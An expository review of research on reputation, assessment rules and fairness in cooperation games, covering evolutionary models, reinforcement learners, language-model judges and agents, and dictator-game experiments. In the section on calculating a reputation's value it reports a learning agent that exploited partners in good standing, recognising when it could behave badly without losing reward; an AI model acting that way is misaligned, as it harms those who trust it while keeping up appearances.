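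Both experiments measured opinions of imaginary people, so they don't show how participants would treat a donor if their own money were at stake. According to the 2020 paper, earlier studies had conflicting results on whether people consider the recipient at all. In one, people tended to look only at what the donor had done, while in others they used information about the recipient even when they had to pay for it.

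### Cooperation without fairness

A rule can keep most people helping each other and still leave others out. Smit and Santos (2024) examined this in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, using a population with a 90 per cent majority and a 10 per cent minority. They cite a study of Airbnb, where hosts and guests have ratings, that found hosts were less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names.

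In their model, observers can judge a donor by one rule when the recipient belongs to the donor's own group and by another when the recipient is an outsider. Each rule is one of the 16 described above, so there are 256 pairs of rules. Donors also know whether the recipient is an outsider. An agent's strategy determines whether it helps a good insider, a bad insider, a good outsider or a bad outsider, so there are 16 possible strategies. Each group can have its own strategy, which gives 65,536 combinations of rules and strategies. Reputations are public, helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5, and mistakes in acting and judging each occur 1 per cent of the time.

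Smit and Santos first calculated which combinations are evolutionarily stable, then measured how cooperative each one is and how fair it is between groups. Cooperativeness is the chance that a random donor helps. Fairness is the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group, so it can be high even when almost nobody helps anyone.

Some rules scored well on fairness or cooperation but not both. Rules that ignored group membership led to high fairness but sometimes to little cooperation. Under some biased rules, majority members helped only each other and minority members helped nobody. Since about 81 per cent of encounters in such a population are between two majority members, most encounters can still end in help even though the minority receives none. A designer who checked only the overall rate of cooperation could easily miss this.

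The majority also has much more influence on the outcome. If majority members never help, the minority doesn't cooperate in any stable combination, but the majority can keep cooperating even if the minority never helps. Majority members meet their own group about nine times in ten, so the rule for insiders matters most to them, while minority members mostly meet outsiders and depend more on the rule for outsiders.

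The combinations that scored highest on both measures used simple standing or stern judging for each kind of encounter, though not necessarily the same rule for both. For example, observers might apply stern judging to insiders and simple standing to outsiders. This pair of rules is biased, but a discriminator who ignores group membership keeps a good reputation in every encounter, so both groups can do equally well. As long as observers used simple standing or stern judging within groups, they could use shunning or even image scoring between groups without losing much cooperation. Using image scoring within groups eliminated cooperation.

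Agents may not reach the good outcome even if it is stable. Smit and Santos therefore also simulated 45 majority and 5 minority agents that learned by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. The agents learned independently and usually chose the action with the higher estimate.

Learning is hard here because helping lowers an agent's payoff at once, while the reward comes later from someone else. Smit and Santos dealt with this by crediting any help an agent received to its most recent action as a donor. Suppose Ann's estimate of the value of helping a good insider starts at 0, and helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 10. With their learning rate of 0.1, her estimate drops to −0.1 when she helps. If another agent then helps her, it rises to 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 ×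 10 = 0.91. But if Ann had refused to help a good insider and then received help from a donor who hadn't yet learned to punish her, her estimate of the value of refusing would have risen instead.

After 250,000 interactions, agents under several of the promising pairs of rules had not reached the fair and cooperative outcome, even when help was worth ten times what the helper gave up. Stern judging and its close variants lost very little. Smit and Santos conclude that independent learners need strict rules to cooperate fairly. When help was worth less, even stern judging usually worked only if some agents began with estimates that led them to help recipients with good reputations, whatever their group. The agents never had to agree on a rule, because the designers imposed it and made every verdict public.

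### Who gets to divide the money

In the donation game, players decide whether to help. *Social norms of fairness with reputation-based role assignment in the dictator game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies assessment rules to decisions about how to divide a sum, using a dictator game in which the dictator either splits it evenly or keeps everything. An observer can pay a small cost to report the dictator's conduct to everyone else.

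Reputation does little to sustain fair splits in the dictator game if chance decides who is the dictator. Helping in the donation game creates value, but splitting 10 dollars evenly only moves money between players. Suppose most players split evenly with good recipients and give bad ones nothing. They average 5 dollars per game with each other. A player who always keeps everything also averages 5 dollars once their bad reputation has spread, getting 10 as dictator and nothing as recipient. Any small disadvantage for the fair players, such as the cost of reporting, then lets greedy players take over.

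Li and colleagues changed the result by making the player with the good name the dictator whenever a good player met a bad one, so greedy players never got to divide the money with a good player. Under stern judging, simple standing and two more of the "leading eight" norms, the fair strategy took over, and in a population of players using it, more than 80 per cent of divisions were even. This success depended on a low cost of reporting, and fairness declined as that cost rose.

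The other four of the leading eight failed because players with a bad reputation couldn't recover. These players become dictators only when they meet each other, and under the fair strategy they keep everything. The four successful rules count this as a justified refusal to share, which restores the dictator's good reputation. Under the other four, the dictator stays bad, so each mistake adds another bad player until no one is left to share with. The rule that matches the participants' verdicts in Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani's experiment is one of the four that failed.

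This kind of fairness is peculiar because people with a bad reputation get nothing from those with a good one, and regain a good reputation by taking everything from others with a bad one. The model is theoretical, and Li and colleagues did not test whether people would accept this way of assigning roles.

### Language models as judges

If people ask a language model whether someone behaved well, the model's assessment rule could affect who gets help. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) extracted the rules of 21 models, the newest from early 2025. They wrote 43,200 short prompts in which a potential donor helped or refused someone who had asked for something, such as food or money. Each prompt told the model whether it had so far thought well or badly of the person in need, and asked it to call the donor good or bad. The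 prompts varied in wording, situation and people's names.

All the models except Llama 2 7B, one of the oldest and smallest, generally rated helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad. When the recipient was bad, most still rated helping as good but varied in how they rated a refusal, which put them somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

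Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 agents who played the donation game and adopted a model's verdicts. The agents could always help, never help or discriminate, and tended to copy strategies that earned more. When reputations were public and help was worth five times what the donor gave up, donors helped in about 96 per cent of encounters under stern judging, 75 per cent under simple standing, 51 per cent under image scoring and 24 per cent under shunning. Most of the language models' rules led to rates between 50 and 75 per cent.

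Simple standing probably does worse than stern judging because it lets agents who help everyone keep their good reputation. These agents can become common, which gives free riders plenty of agents to exploit. Under stern judging, agents who help free riders lose their good reputation and the help that comes with it.

The ranking changed completely when each agent kept its own opinions. Llama 3.3 70B's rule, which had been the best with public reputations, now produced almost no cooperation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which was close to image scoring, supported moderate cooperation in both cases. So which model is the better judge depends on how well opinions spread among its users.

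Instructions didn't reliably improve the models' judgement. Pires and colleagues told four models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, and all four moved towards image scoring. This shift helps when opinions are private, but when reputations are public it moves the models away from the rules that work best. Nearly all the models also judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background that the names suggested. Their verdicts varied even more with the situation described.

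The simulation shows what would happen if everyone consulted the same model and always accepted its judgement. Pires and colleagues did not test whether people do this, and they acknowledge that the effect of such advice on people's judgements of cooperation is largely unexplored.

Wei and colleagues tested two newer models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on their three-player game. They labelled the actions X and Y so that words such as "cooperate" would not influence the answers, and ran each case 50 times. Given only the game and the players' reputations, both models judged much as image scoring would. When told what the leading eight have in common, or that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riding, the models became more willing to approve of refusing to cooperate, mainly when both of the other players were bad. With just one bad player in the group, they approved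 of it in only a minority of runs.

Wei and colleagues call the models "overly forgiving" and unreliable at preventing exploitation in the long run. This forgiveness benefits free riders and hurts anyone who tries to punish them by refusing to help, since the models usually disapprove of refusing. The theory's standard is also demanding. People in Yamamoto and colleagues' experiments approved of helping bad recipients too, and didn't actively approve of refusing them. A model that judged strictly enough for the theory might therefore seem harsh to its users.

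### Adding agents with fixed strategies

Machines can also play the game. Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, added agents with fixed strategies to a simulated population with public reputations, in which everyone else could copy whoever earned more. Without these agents, there was little cooperation when help was worth only twice its cost. When about 5 per cent of the population were fixed discriminators, nearly everyone cooperated under simple standing and stern judging. When help was worth just 1.1 times its cost, the same result required about 15 per cent.

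The fixed discriminators never give up their strategy, so free riders always meet some agents who refuse them, and there is always a discriminator for others to copy. Cooperation still rose, though by less, when Pires and Santos prevented the others from copying the fixed agents. Free riders exploited fixed agents that always helped, and the rest of the population cooperated no more than before. Any existing cooperation disappeared when the population included a small number of agents that never helped.

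In the 2025 model by the same researchers, reputations are private and everyone occasionally meets a single artificial agent. The others judge this agent only by whether it helps, because research suggests that people judge machines by their actions and other people by their intentions. When the agent was a discriminator, it increased cooperation under all four assessment rules. Occasional meetings were enough under simple standing. Stern judging and shunning required more frequent meetings, and cooperation rose suddenly once meetings were frequent enough.

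Disagreement among the other agents fell under simple standing and stern judging but rose under shunning, where most had agreed that nearly everyone was bad, so greater agreement does not always explain the artificial agent's effect. In each case, the artificial agent made the reputations of helpers and free riders more distinct, so free riders got less help. When the other agents met it often, most of them stopped discriminating and helped everyone, leaving the artificial agent to refuse free riders. The "humans" in both models are simulated agents that copy successful strategies, and neither study tested people.

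## Agents that learn to act on reputation

An assessment rule can make cooperation stable without making it easy to learn. Suppose a donor who helps loses 1 point and the recipient gains 5, and Ann is a reinforcement learner who starts out acting at random. When she helps, she loses the point immediately, while any benefit from a better reputation comes later, from someone else, after unrelated gains and losses. That benefit also depends on other agents treating people with good reputations better, and at the start none of them do, because they are acting at random too. Ann gets help about half the time whatever her reputation, so refusing leaves her 1 point better off on average, and she learns to refuse. The other agents learn to refuse too, so a good reputation still brings no benefit.

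In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) call the learner's difficulty the "influence attribution problem". If Ann helps Bob, Bob's report affects how Carol treats Ann. That in turn affects Carol's own reputation, and so how Dan treats her. A learner that judges its actions only by the rewards that follow has to separate these effects from a lot of random variation. Such learners often end up acting the same way regardless of the other agent's reputation. Smit and Santos eased the problem by crediting any help an agent received to its latest action as a donor, but this could reward a refusal if that was the agent's latest action.

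Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much cooperation is lost in this way. Ten agents used Q-learning to play a two-way donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which both partners decide at the same time whether to help. A central observer used the stern judging rule to give each agent a public reputation. When help was worth five times its cost, the agents cooperated hardly more than when every agent was rated bad regardless of its actions. When help was worth ten times its cost, cooperation reached only 40 per cent.

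Evolutionary models predict 70 per cent or more at a ratio of five, with the same rule and population size. In those models, agents can copy the whole strategy of helping those with good reputations and refusing those with bad ones. A Q-learner has to assemble it from separate experiences, and most of the early ones favour refusing.

### A built-in concern for reputation

A designer can avoid the long wait by making a good reputation rewarding in itself. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, did this with the reward

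$$r = r_e - \alpha\max(\bar c - c_{\text{self}},\,0) - \beta\max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar c,\,0)$$

Here $r_e$ is what the agent earns in the game, $c_{\text{self}}$ is how much it has recently contributed, and $\bar c$ is the group's average contribution. The formula has the same form as Fehr and Schmidt's, but it compares contributions instead of earnings.

McKee and colleagues used Clean Up, the same orchard game as Hughes and colleagues, in which someone has to leave the apples to clean the river. Each cleaning step adds 1 to an agent's contribution score, which fades by 3 per cent per step. They drew each agent's alpha, the penalty per unit below the average score, from between 2.4 and 3.0, and its beta, the penalty per unit above it, from between 0.16 and 0.20. An agent with an alpha of 2.7 loses the equivalent of 2.7 apples at every step when it is one unit below the average, but less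 than a fifth of an apple when it is one unit above. An agent that has fallen behind therefore gains immediately from cleaning, even if no other agent treats it better afterwards.

McKee and colleagues compared an identifiable condition, in which agents received everyone's contribution scores, with an anonymous condition, in which agents received only the contributions of players within nine squares. The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition and recruited 120 people, who played in both conditions. Both agents and people were tested in groups of five. For people in the identifiable condition, the players had different colours and a bar showed each one's contribution. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike and people saw only their own bar.

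| Group average | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | People, anonymous | People, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 299 | 422 | 337 | 396 |
| Points earned | 339 | 604 | 982 | 1,227 |
| Turn-taking | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Territoriality | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Turn-taking is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate. Territoriality is 0 if the players clean exactly the same places and 1 if their areas never overlap.

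All four measures moved in the same direction for agents and people. The increase in cleaning is weak evidence for the model, because the formula penalises agents that clean less than average. The other two patterns are better evidence, because the formula does not specify when or where to clean. Turn-taking might develop because contribution scores fade, so the player who has gone longest without cleaning tends to have the most to gain from cleaning next.

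Identifiability increased cleaning by 41 per cent among agents and 18 per cent among people, and it increased turn-taking almost five times as much among agents as among people. These effects are not directly comparable, because people played rounds twice as long, with faster-growing apples and different fines. McKee and colleagues also chose alpha and beta themselves instead of estimating them from people's behaviour.

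The experiment also doesn't show that people have the motive in the formula. Participants said they cared more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.0 on a seven-point scale) than when they were anonymous (1.8). But the bars also showed them how much everyone else was cleaning. Conditional cooperators could have matched the others' efforts without caring about their own reputation, and anyone who wanted to fine the laziest player could now identify them. The study had no rival model with which to test the formula against these other motives.

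Most of the same researchers returned to the subject in 2025 in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. Other work has tried to make agents learn more of the reputation system themselves. In a 2023 model by Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues, for example, agents used public sanctions to learn which behaviour their group punishes. In McKee's model, by contrast, the designers decided that cleaning was good, and the agents only had to learn to do enough of it.

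### Learning to judge as well as to act

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two ways of getting their Q-learners to cooperate, at first with stern judging still imposed on the agents. One was to add agents with a fixed strategy of helping only partners with a good reputation. When two of the ten agents were of this kind, the learners reliably began to cooperate, and most of them learned the same strategy.

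A rough calculation that assumes the other learners ignore reputation gives the same threshold. If two of a learner's nine possible partners are fixed agents, a good reputation earns 5 points in an average of two rounds out of nine. That is about 1.1 points per round, slightly more than the 1 point the learner gives up by helping. With only one fixed agent, a good reputation earns about 0.56 points per round, which is less than the learner gives up. The fixed agents ensure that there is a reward to discover, though they don't shorten the delay before it arrives.

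The other way was "introspection", in which each agent's reward combined its payoff in the game with the payoff it would get from playing against itself. An agent that would help someone with the same reputation as itself gets 4 points from this imaginary game, and one that wouldn't gets nothing. Introspection raised cooperation to at most 75 per cent, because the agents didn't always learn the same meaning for the labels. "Good" and "bad" are just 1 and 0 to a learner, so some agents learned to help those labelled 1 and others to help those labelled 0. Either custom works if everyone follows it, but a mixture doesn't. The fixed agents had prevented this confusion by always rewarding the same label.

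Anastassacos and colleagues then removed the central observer. After each game, a randomly chosen agent judged both players. The agents had to learn how to judge, but they earned nothing for judging well. Without help, they learned to refuse everyone. When half the population were fixed agents, cooperation among the learners reached only 30 per cent. Adding introspection as well raised it to 80 per cent, and the agents settled on image scoring in about three quarters of cases.

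It is surprising that image scoring lasted, because agents in evolutionary models abandon it when punishing a free rider damages their own good reputation. It probably lasted here because half the population were fixed agents, which kept refusing to help free riders regardless of the effect on their own reputations.

*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does without fixed agents. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each agent had one neural network for deciding whether to cooperate and another for rating its neighbours. An agent's reputation, *P*, was a running average of the ratings it received, between 0 and 1. The agent learned from the reward

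$$r = \beta\, r_{\text{env}} + (1-\beta)\,P\, r_{\text{env}}$$

where $r_{\text{env}}$ is its payoff from the games and β, which is unrelated to the guilt weight, sets how much of the reward is independent of reputation.

Suppose β is 0.6, mutual cooperation pays 1, and a defector gets 1.37 from a cooperator. A defector with a reputation of 0 learns as if it had earned 0.82. A cooperator with a reputation of 0.75 learns as if it had earned 0.90, so cooperation now looks better. However, the formula scales losses as well as gains. When neighbours exploit an agent, it learns from the full loss if its reputation is perfect, but from only 60 per cent of it if its reputation is 0.

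Training alternates between the two networks. The agents play, rate one another and adjust how they act. They then play again, and each adjusts how it rates others according to how its neighbours now treat it. An agent therefore benefits from rating a defector badly if the defector then learns to cooperate with it. Agents are also penalised for disagreeing with others who rate the same neighbour. A small penalty worked best, and cooperation fell when agreement mattered as much as the payoffs.

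The method, called LR2, produced 98 per cent cooperation when the payoff was 1.3 for exploiting a cooperator and −0.3 for being exploited. Agents that could see reputations but learned from their ordinary payoffs did not cooperate at all. In a milder version, with payoffs of 1.1 and −0.1, seeing reputations was enough for 95 per cent cooperation. The agents learn what deserves a good reputation, but Ren and colleagues built the concern for reputation into the reward, and cooperation depends on it when temptation is strong.

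The advantage of learning the ratings is less clear. Ren and colleagues also tested fixed assessment rules with different payoffs for exploiting a cooperator:

| Payoff for exploiting a cooperator | Learned ratings | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 82% | 80% | 52% | 0% |
| 1.33 | 55% | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| 1.35 | 33% | 28% | 42% | 0% |
| 1.37 | 15% | 11% | 37% | 0% |

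The learned ratings did only slightly better than image scoring, and simple standing did better than both when the temptation was strongest. Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method generally outperforms the fixed rules, particularly in harder dilemmas. The method's results also depended heavily on the setting. At a payoff of 1.30, cooperation fell from 82 to 35 per cent when a tenth of the agents ignored reputation, and to zero when three tenths did. Cooperation nearly disappeared when each agent had eight neighbours instead of four.

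### Calculating what a reputation is worth

Lin and colleagues calculate how much a good reputation will earn, instead of adding a reward for having one. In their version of the donation game, a donor gives any amount between 0 and 1, and the recipient then publishes a rating of the donor. The learner has to decide how much to give and how to rate others.

Suppose a full gift costs the donor 1 and is worth 5 to the recipient. Considering only the next donor Ann meets, the gain from giving slightly more is

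$$-1 + 5\times\frac{\partial\,\text{rating}}{\partial\,\text{gift}}\times\frac{\partial\,\text{reputation}}{\partial\,\text{rating}}\times\frac{\partial\,\text{next gift}}{\partial\,\text{reputation}}$$

Each fraction is the change in the upper quantity for a small change in the lower one. Suppose each rating equals the gift, reputation is the average of two ratings, and the next donor's gift equals Ann's reputation. The fractions are then 1, 0.5 and 1. If Ann gives 0.1 more, she loses 0.1 and receives 0.05 more from the next donor, which is worth 0.25 to her, so she should give more. The full calculation adds up every such chain through every agent, including the effects of Ann's ratings of other people.

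Ann can't see how the others make decisions, so the algorithm has to estimate these fractions:

1. The learner plays a batch of games and records everyone's public gifts and ratings.
2. It trains a small neural network to imitate how each of the other agents gives, and another to imitate how that agent rates.
3. It freezes these networks and replays the recorded sequence of meetings with the networks in place of the real agents.
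4. It calculates how its total reward in the replay would change if it gave or rated slightly differently, and adjusts its own behaviour accordingly.
5. After several adjustments, it plays real games again and updates the networks.

In the main test, the learner faced two agents with fixed strategies. One never gave anything, and the other gave more when both its own reputation and the learner's were high, so the learner had to earn a good reputation and rate this partner highly. The learner earned 99 per cent of the full-cooperation benchmark. Standard trial-and-error methods and LR2 learned to give almost nothing to anyone. LR2's failure here is weak evidence of how it works on a grid of learners, because its ratings are supposed to change how neighbours learn, and these opponents couldn't learn.

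When each pair met only once, an agent's conduct could affect how others treated it only through its reputation. The learner's earnings fell to 79 per cent of the benchmark, and it stopped varying its ratings, although it still gave different amounts to partners with different reputations. Part of its original success had therefore come from dealing repeatedly with the same partners.

The method handles the delay and the long chain of strangers. But in every test, one learner joined a population whose strategies were fixed, and in the hard cases at least some of that population responded to reputation. Lin and colleagues did not test whether a population of such learners would start rewarding good reputations if no one was already doing so.

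The learner also tries to maximize only its own reward. In a prisoner's dilemma with two agents that used stern judging, it learned to exploit partners in good standing. Better learning about reputation can therefore produce an agent that recognizes when it can behave badly without reducing its reward.

### Reputation in words

Language-model agents can learn without trial and error that a good reputation may benefit them. Their training text describes gossip and revenge, and a prompt can specify that others will hear what they did. The agents still have to guess whether the others will act on that information.

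Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied how cooperation changes over several generations of agents in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents played a donation game in which donors could see some of the recipient's past behavior. The half with the most resources at the end of each generation survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before devising their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations and earned more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which in turn earned more than groups of GPT-4o. When agents could also spend resources to punish one another, only the Claude groups benefited.

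*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes one limit of this experiment, that each model played only with copies of itself. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes another, that the game had a fixed number of rounds. Game theory predicts that purely selfish players who knew this would give nothing in the last round, therefore nothing in the round before, and so on back to the start. The Claude groups were still generous, which may reflect habits from the models' training that worked well because every partner shared them.

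Zhu and colleagues designed a system, ALIGN, to test whether agents told to maximise their own long-term reward would cooperate if they could gossip. In their donation game, no pair met twice, and players alternated between donor and recipient. After each decision, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Before acting, an agent could consult all past messages, its own experience and its earlier reflections.

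Because players alternate between roles, a donor who pays *c* now could receive *b* in the next round. Helping can therefore pay if

$$\gamma b \ge c$$

where γ is how much the agent values a point in the next round compared with a point now. This holds only if the game has no known end and future donors act on the gossip. If nobody acts on it, refusing everyone is also an equilibrium.

In the game with no known end, six of the eight models never helped anyone without gossip. The other two, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, helped 36 per cent and 8 per cent of the time. With gossip, the rates ranged from 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 per cent for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1. When the game had a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some of the chat models kept helping. Reasoning models generally helped more as γ rose.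 These results suggest that the reasoning models helped because they expected to benefit. In their written reflections, agents that cooperated often explained that a good reputation would bring help later.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents that 1 was the positive signal. Even then, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages. Like the Q-learners, these agents needed to agree on what the labels meant, and ordinary words of praise and criticism made this easy.

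The gossip also gave agents some protection against cheats. Agents gradually stopped helping a player that always refused to help. Most models earned more than a pair of cheats that praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else, because agents could compare the messages with their own experience.

### Why reputation worked less well in CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with a partner who may keep all the proceeds. When they played each game once, the models averaged 0.07 on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

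When the same players met repeatedly, the average rose to 0.59. When players changed partners every round but could see each new partner's recent record, it was 0.32. It fell to 0.23 when they could also see the records of the partner's earlier partners, although this information could have helped them recognise a justified refusal. Agreements that the players proposed and voted on worked better than repetition or reputation. Contracts with payments between players scored 0.80, and mediators that acted on the players' behalf scored 0.70.

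The models were also less cooperative towards partners who had cooperated in the previous round than towards partners with no history. They did respond to the records, because when a partner had just defected, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time. Timing may explain part of the difference. Partners have no history only in the first round. By the time a model meets a partner who has just cooperated, it may have encountered several defections and have one on its own record. A model that predicts it will be punished or exploited has less reason to cooperate, even with a partner who has behaved well. To separate the effect of timing from that of the partner's record, researchers would have to introduce newcomers later in the game.

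Tewolde and colleagues also told each model to maximise its own points, so the agents' goals don't explain the difference from ALIGN. With that goal, an agent's cooperation depends on whether it expects others to reward it, and the two systems gave agents very different reasons to expect a reward.

In ALIGN, each model's results came from a group of agents that all ran that model and read the same public messages, which contained judgements as well as facts. An agent that read harsh criticism of a donor could reasonably expect the others to interpret it the same way. In *CoopEval*, different models played together, and some of them defected often. They saw records of actions with neutral labels, and each had to decide alone what a past defection meant. Their written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58 per cent of cases, more than under any other arrangement. Repeated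 play avoids much of this uncertainty, because an agent needs only its current partner to respond to what it does.

The donors in Vallinder and Hughes's study had no gossip either, and saw only recent conduct, but their partners were copies of the same model. The results fit the idea that reputation is easier to use when partners are similar, but the large differences between Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o show that similarity alone isn't enough.

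In ALIGN, cooperation generally rose when the future mattered more, as the theory predicts. But in *CoopEval*'s reputation settings, models cooperated slightly less when another round was more likely, a result Tewolde and colleagues call counterintuitive. They also cooperated less when records were longer, possibly because they handle long histories badly. These models may therefore have been reacting to the records without working out what a good reputation would earn them.

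None of these experiments varied the mix of models and the kind of information separately. Giving *CoopEval*'s mixed population the gossip messages from ALIGN would show whether these messages can make up for partners being unfamiliar.

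## Context: why the same division is fair in one setting and unfair in another

People judge whether a division is fair partly by a partner's record, but they may also consider who earned the money, what else the divider could have done, and whether a person or a machine made the choice. Experimenters study these features by changing one at a time while keeping the amounts of money the same. A formula based only on final amounts predicts that behaviour won't change, so any change in behaviour shows an effect the formula leaves out.

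### Earned money

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave student dictators 10 dollars each and their recipients 5. The dictators could then give the recipient up to 5 dollars or take up to 5. When the money was a gift from the experimenter, 10 per cent of dictators gave anything, and the median dictator took 4.50 dollars. List repeated the game with students who had first spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity, a job that paid dictators 10 dollars and recipients 5. This time 66 per cent of dictators neither gave nor took, 28 per cent took something and 6 per cent gave.

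When both players had earned their money, most dictators left both shares alone, even though the recipients had done the same job for half the pay. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts the same choices whether or not the money was earned, because the possible final amounts are identical.

Earning the money can also make dictators keep more of it. Buchanan (2017), in *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*, cites an experiment by Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren in which 97 per cent of dictators kept everything, compared with a little over a third in dictator games generally. The dictators in this experiment had earned their money, but they were also anonymous and playing for high stakes, so earning alone may not explain the whole difference.

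The evidence from the ultimatum game is less consistent. Bicchieri describes an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues in which proposers who had won their role in a quiz offered less than proposers who got it by chance, and responders refused no more often. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three failed attempts to reproduce this effect, with more than 1,250 participants in total. Perhaps the fear of refusal keeps offers up even when proposers feel entitled to more. *Replication*, a dictator-game study in Bogotá, found that the source of the money mattered there too, but the effect differed in size from that in the original North American studies. A designer who gives an agent a variable for "earned" would therefore still have to work out how much it counts in each game and place.

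### Equality, merit and need

Suppose Ann and Bob pick apples and sell them for 12 dollars. Ann picked two thirds of the apples, and Bob has no money for food. If they divide the money equally, each gets 6 dollars. If they divide it by merit, Ann gets 8 and Bob gets 4. If they divide it by need, Ann might get 3 and Bob 9. An offer of 3 dollars from Ann is therefore three quarters of Bob's share by merit, but only half of his equal share and a third of his share by need. Bob might accept the offer if he judges it by merit and refuse it if he judges it by equality or need.

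People often agree on which standard of fairness applies. In Bicchieri's example, most people think merit should decide who gets a scholarship but not who gets a transplant organ. When people disagree, they usually differ on how much weight to give a reason that both sides accept. Local custom also matters, as the contrast between the Derung villagers and their neighbours downstream showed.

People disagree about what is fair even in a dictator game with no such details. In Bicchieri's survey of students, most thought the dictator should split the 10 dollars evenly, but 21 per cent thought the dictator should keep everything. Nearly 56 per cent thought that no division would be unfair.

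### The options and the words

Responders refuse an 80–20 split more often when the proposer could have offered an even one. Dictators also react to options they don't use. In List's ordinary dictator game, dictators had 10 dollars, recipients had 5, and dictators could only give. In that version, 71 per cent gave something. When dictators could also take 1 dollar, 35 per cent gave, and when they could take 5, 10 per cent did.

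A stable dislike of inequality can't explain why a dictator who would give 1 dollar keeps all 10 once taking 1 dollar is also allowed. Giving the dollar means they prefer ending with 9 dollars and the recipient with 6 to ending with 10 and 5. The option to take adds an outcome of 11 and 4, which is even more unequal, so it gives them no reason to take or to stop giving. List's explanation is that the options change what people expect of the dictator. Keeping the 10 is the most selfish choice when the only alternative is giving, but it looks fairly decent when the dictator could have taken the recipient's money.

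Drouvelis (2023), in *Dictator giving and taking*, found that adding an option to take reduced giving among 165 people playing the dictator role in Botswana, but by much less than in earlier Western experiments.

Describing the whole choice as taking has the opposite effect. In a "taking game", the money starts with the recipient and the dictator decides how much to take. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, combined 39 experiments and found that recipients got about 35.5 per cent of the money in taking games and 27.5 per cent in ordinary dictator games. Dictators seem to treat the money as belonging partly to whoever holds it first. In List's game, by contrast, the dictators held their own money, and the option to take made not giving look better.

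Words can also suggest a different kind of situation. When Hoffman and colleagues called the proposer a "seller" and the responder a "buyer", proposers offered less and responders still accepted. Bicchieri argues that people expect sellers to try to make a profit, so they don't see a low offer as mean. People also give more when they can see the recipient. Bicchieri cites an experiment by Bruno Frey and Iris Bohnet in which dictators with 13 Swiss francs gave an average of 3.38 to someone they couldn't see and 6.25 to someone they faced without speaking.

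### What other people do

The students in Giorgetta and colleagues' experiment refused more low offers from a group they believed to be generous than from another group, although both groups made the same offers. Other people's behaviour can also lead someone to punish a division they wouldn't call unfair. Of the 70 students in Bicchieri's survey who thought no division was unfair, 24 would have cancelled at least one as outside observers.

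People also care how a partner has behaved in the past, even when the split on offer is equal. Bicchieri describes an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler that offered participants two even splits. They could share 12 dollars with someone who had earlier kept 18 dollars out of 20, or share 10 dollars with someone who had divided 20 evenly. The second choice left them 1 dollar worse off, but 74 per cent preferred it.

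### When a machine decides for someone

Responders accept lower offers from a device that makes them at random than from a person. A language model that makes offers on a person's behalf differs from such a device because someone chose to use it and will receive the money.

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) measured the norms for this case with a method devised by Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber. Participants rate how appropriate each possible action is, and earn a bonus if a rating matches the one most other participants gave. The bonus encourages them to report what they think others approve of instead of their own opinions.

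In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated the appropriateness of all 11 whole-pound divisions of 10 pounds in a dictator game. About half read that a person had chosen the division, and the rest read that the person had left the choice to a language model. Both groups rated an even split highest on average. But the second group gave lower ratings than the first to the eight divisions that gave the recipient 0 to 7 pounds. The largest difference was 0.21, on a scale from −1 to 1, for a gift of 4 pounds, and the difference for the even split was almost as large.

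Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people want more equal offers from a machine, but the ratings fit this only partly. If people simply expected more generosity from a machine, they would have had no reason to mark down gifts of 6 or 7 pounds. Some may have objected to leaving the choice to a machine at all, but that can't be the whole explanation either, because ratings fell more for divisions that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient.

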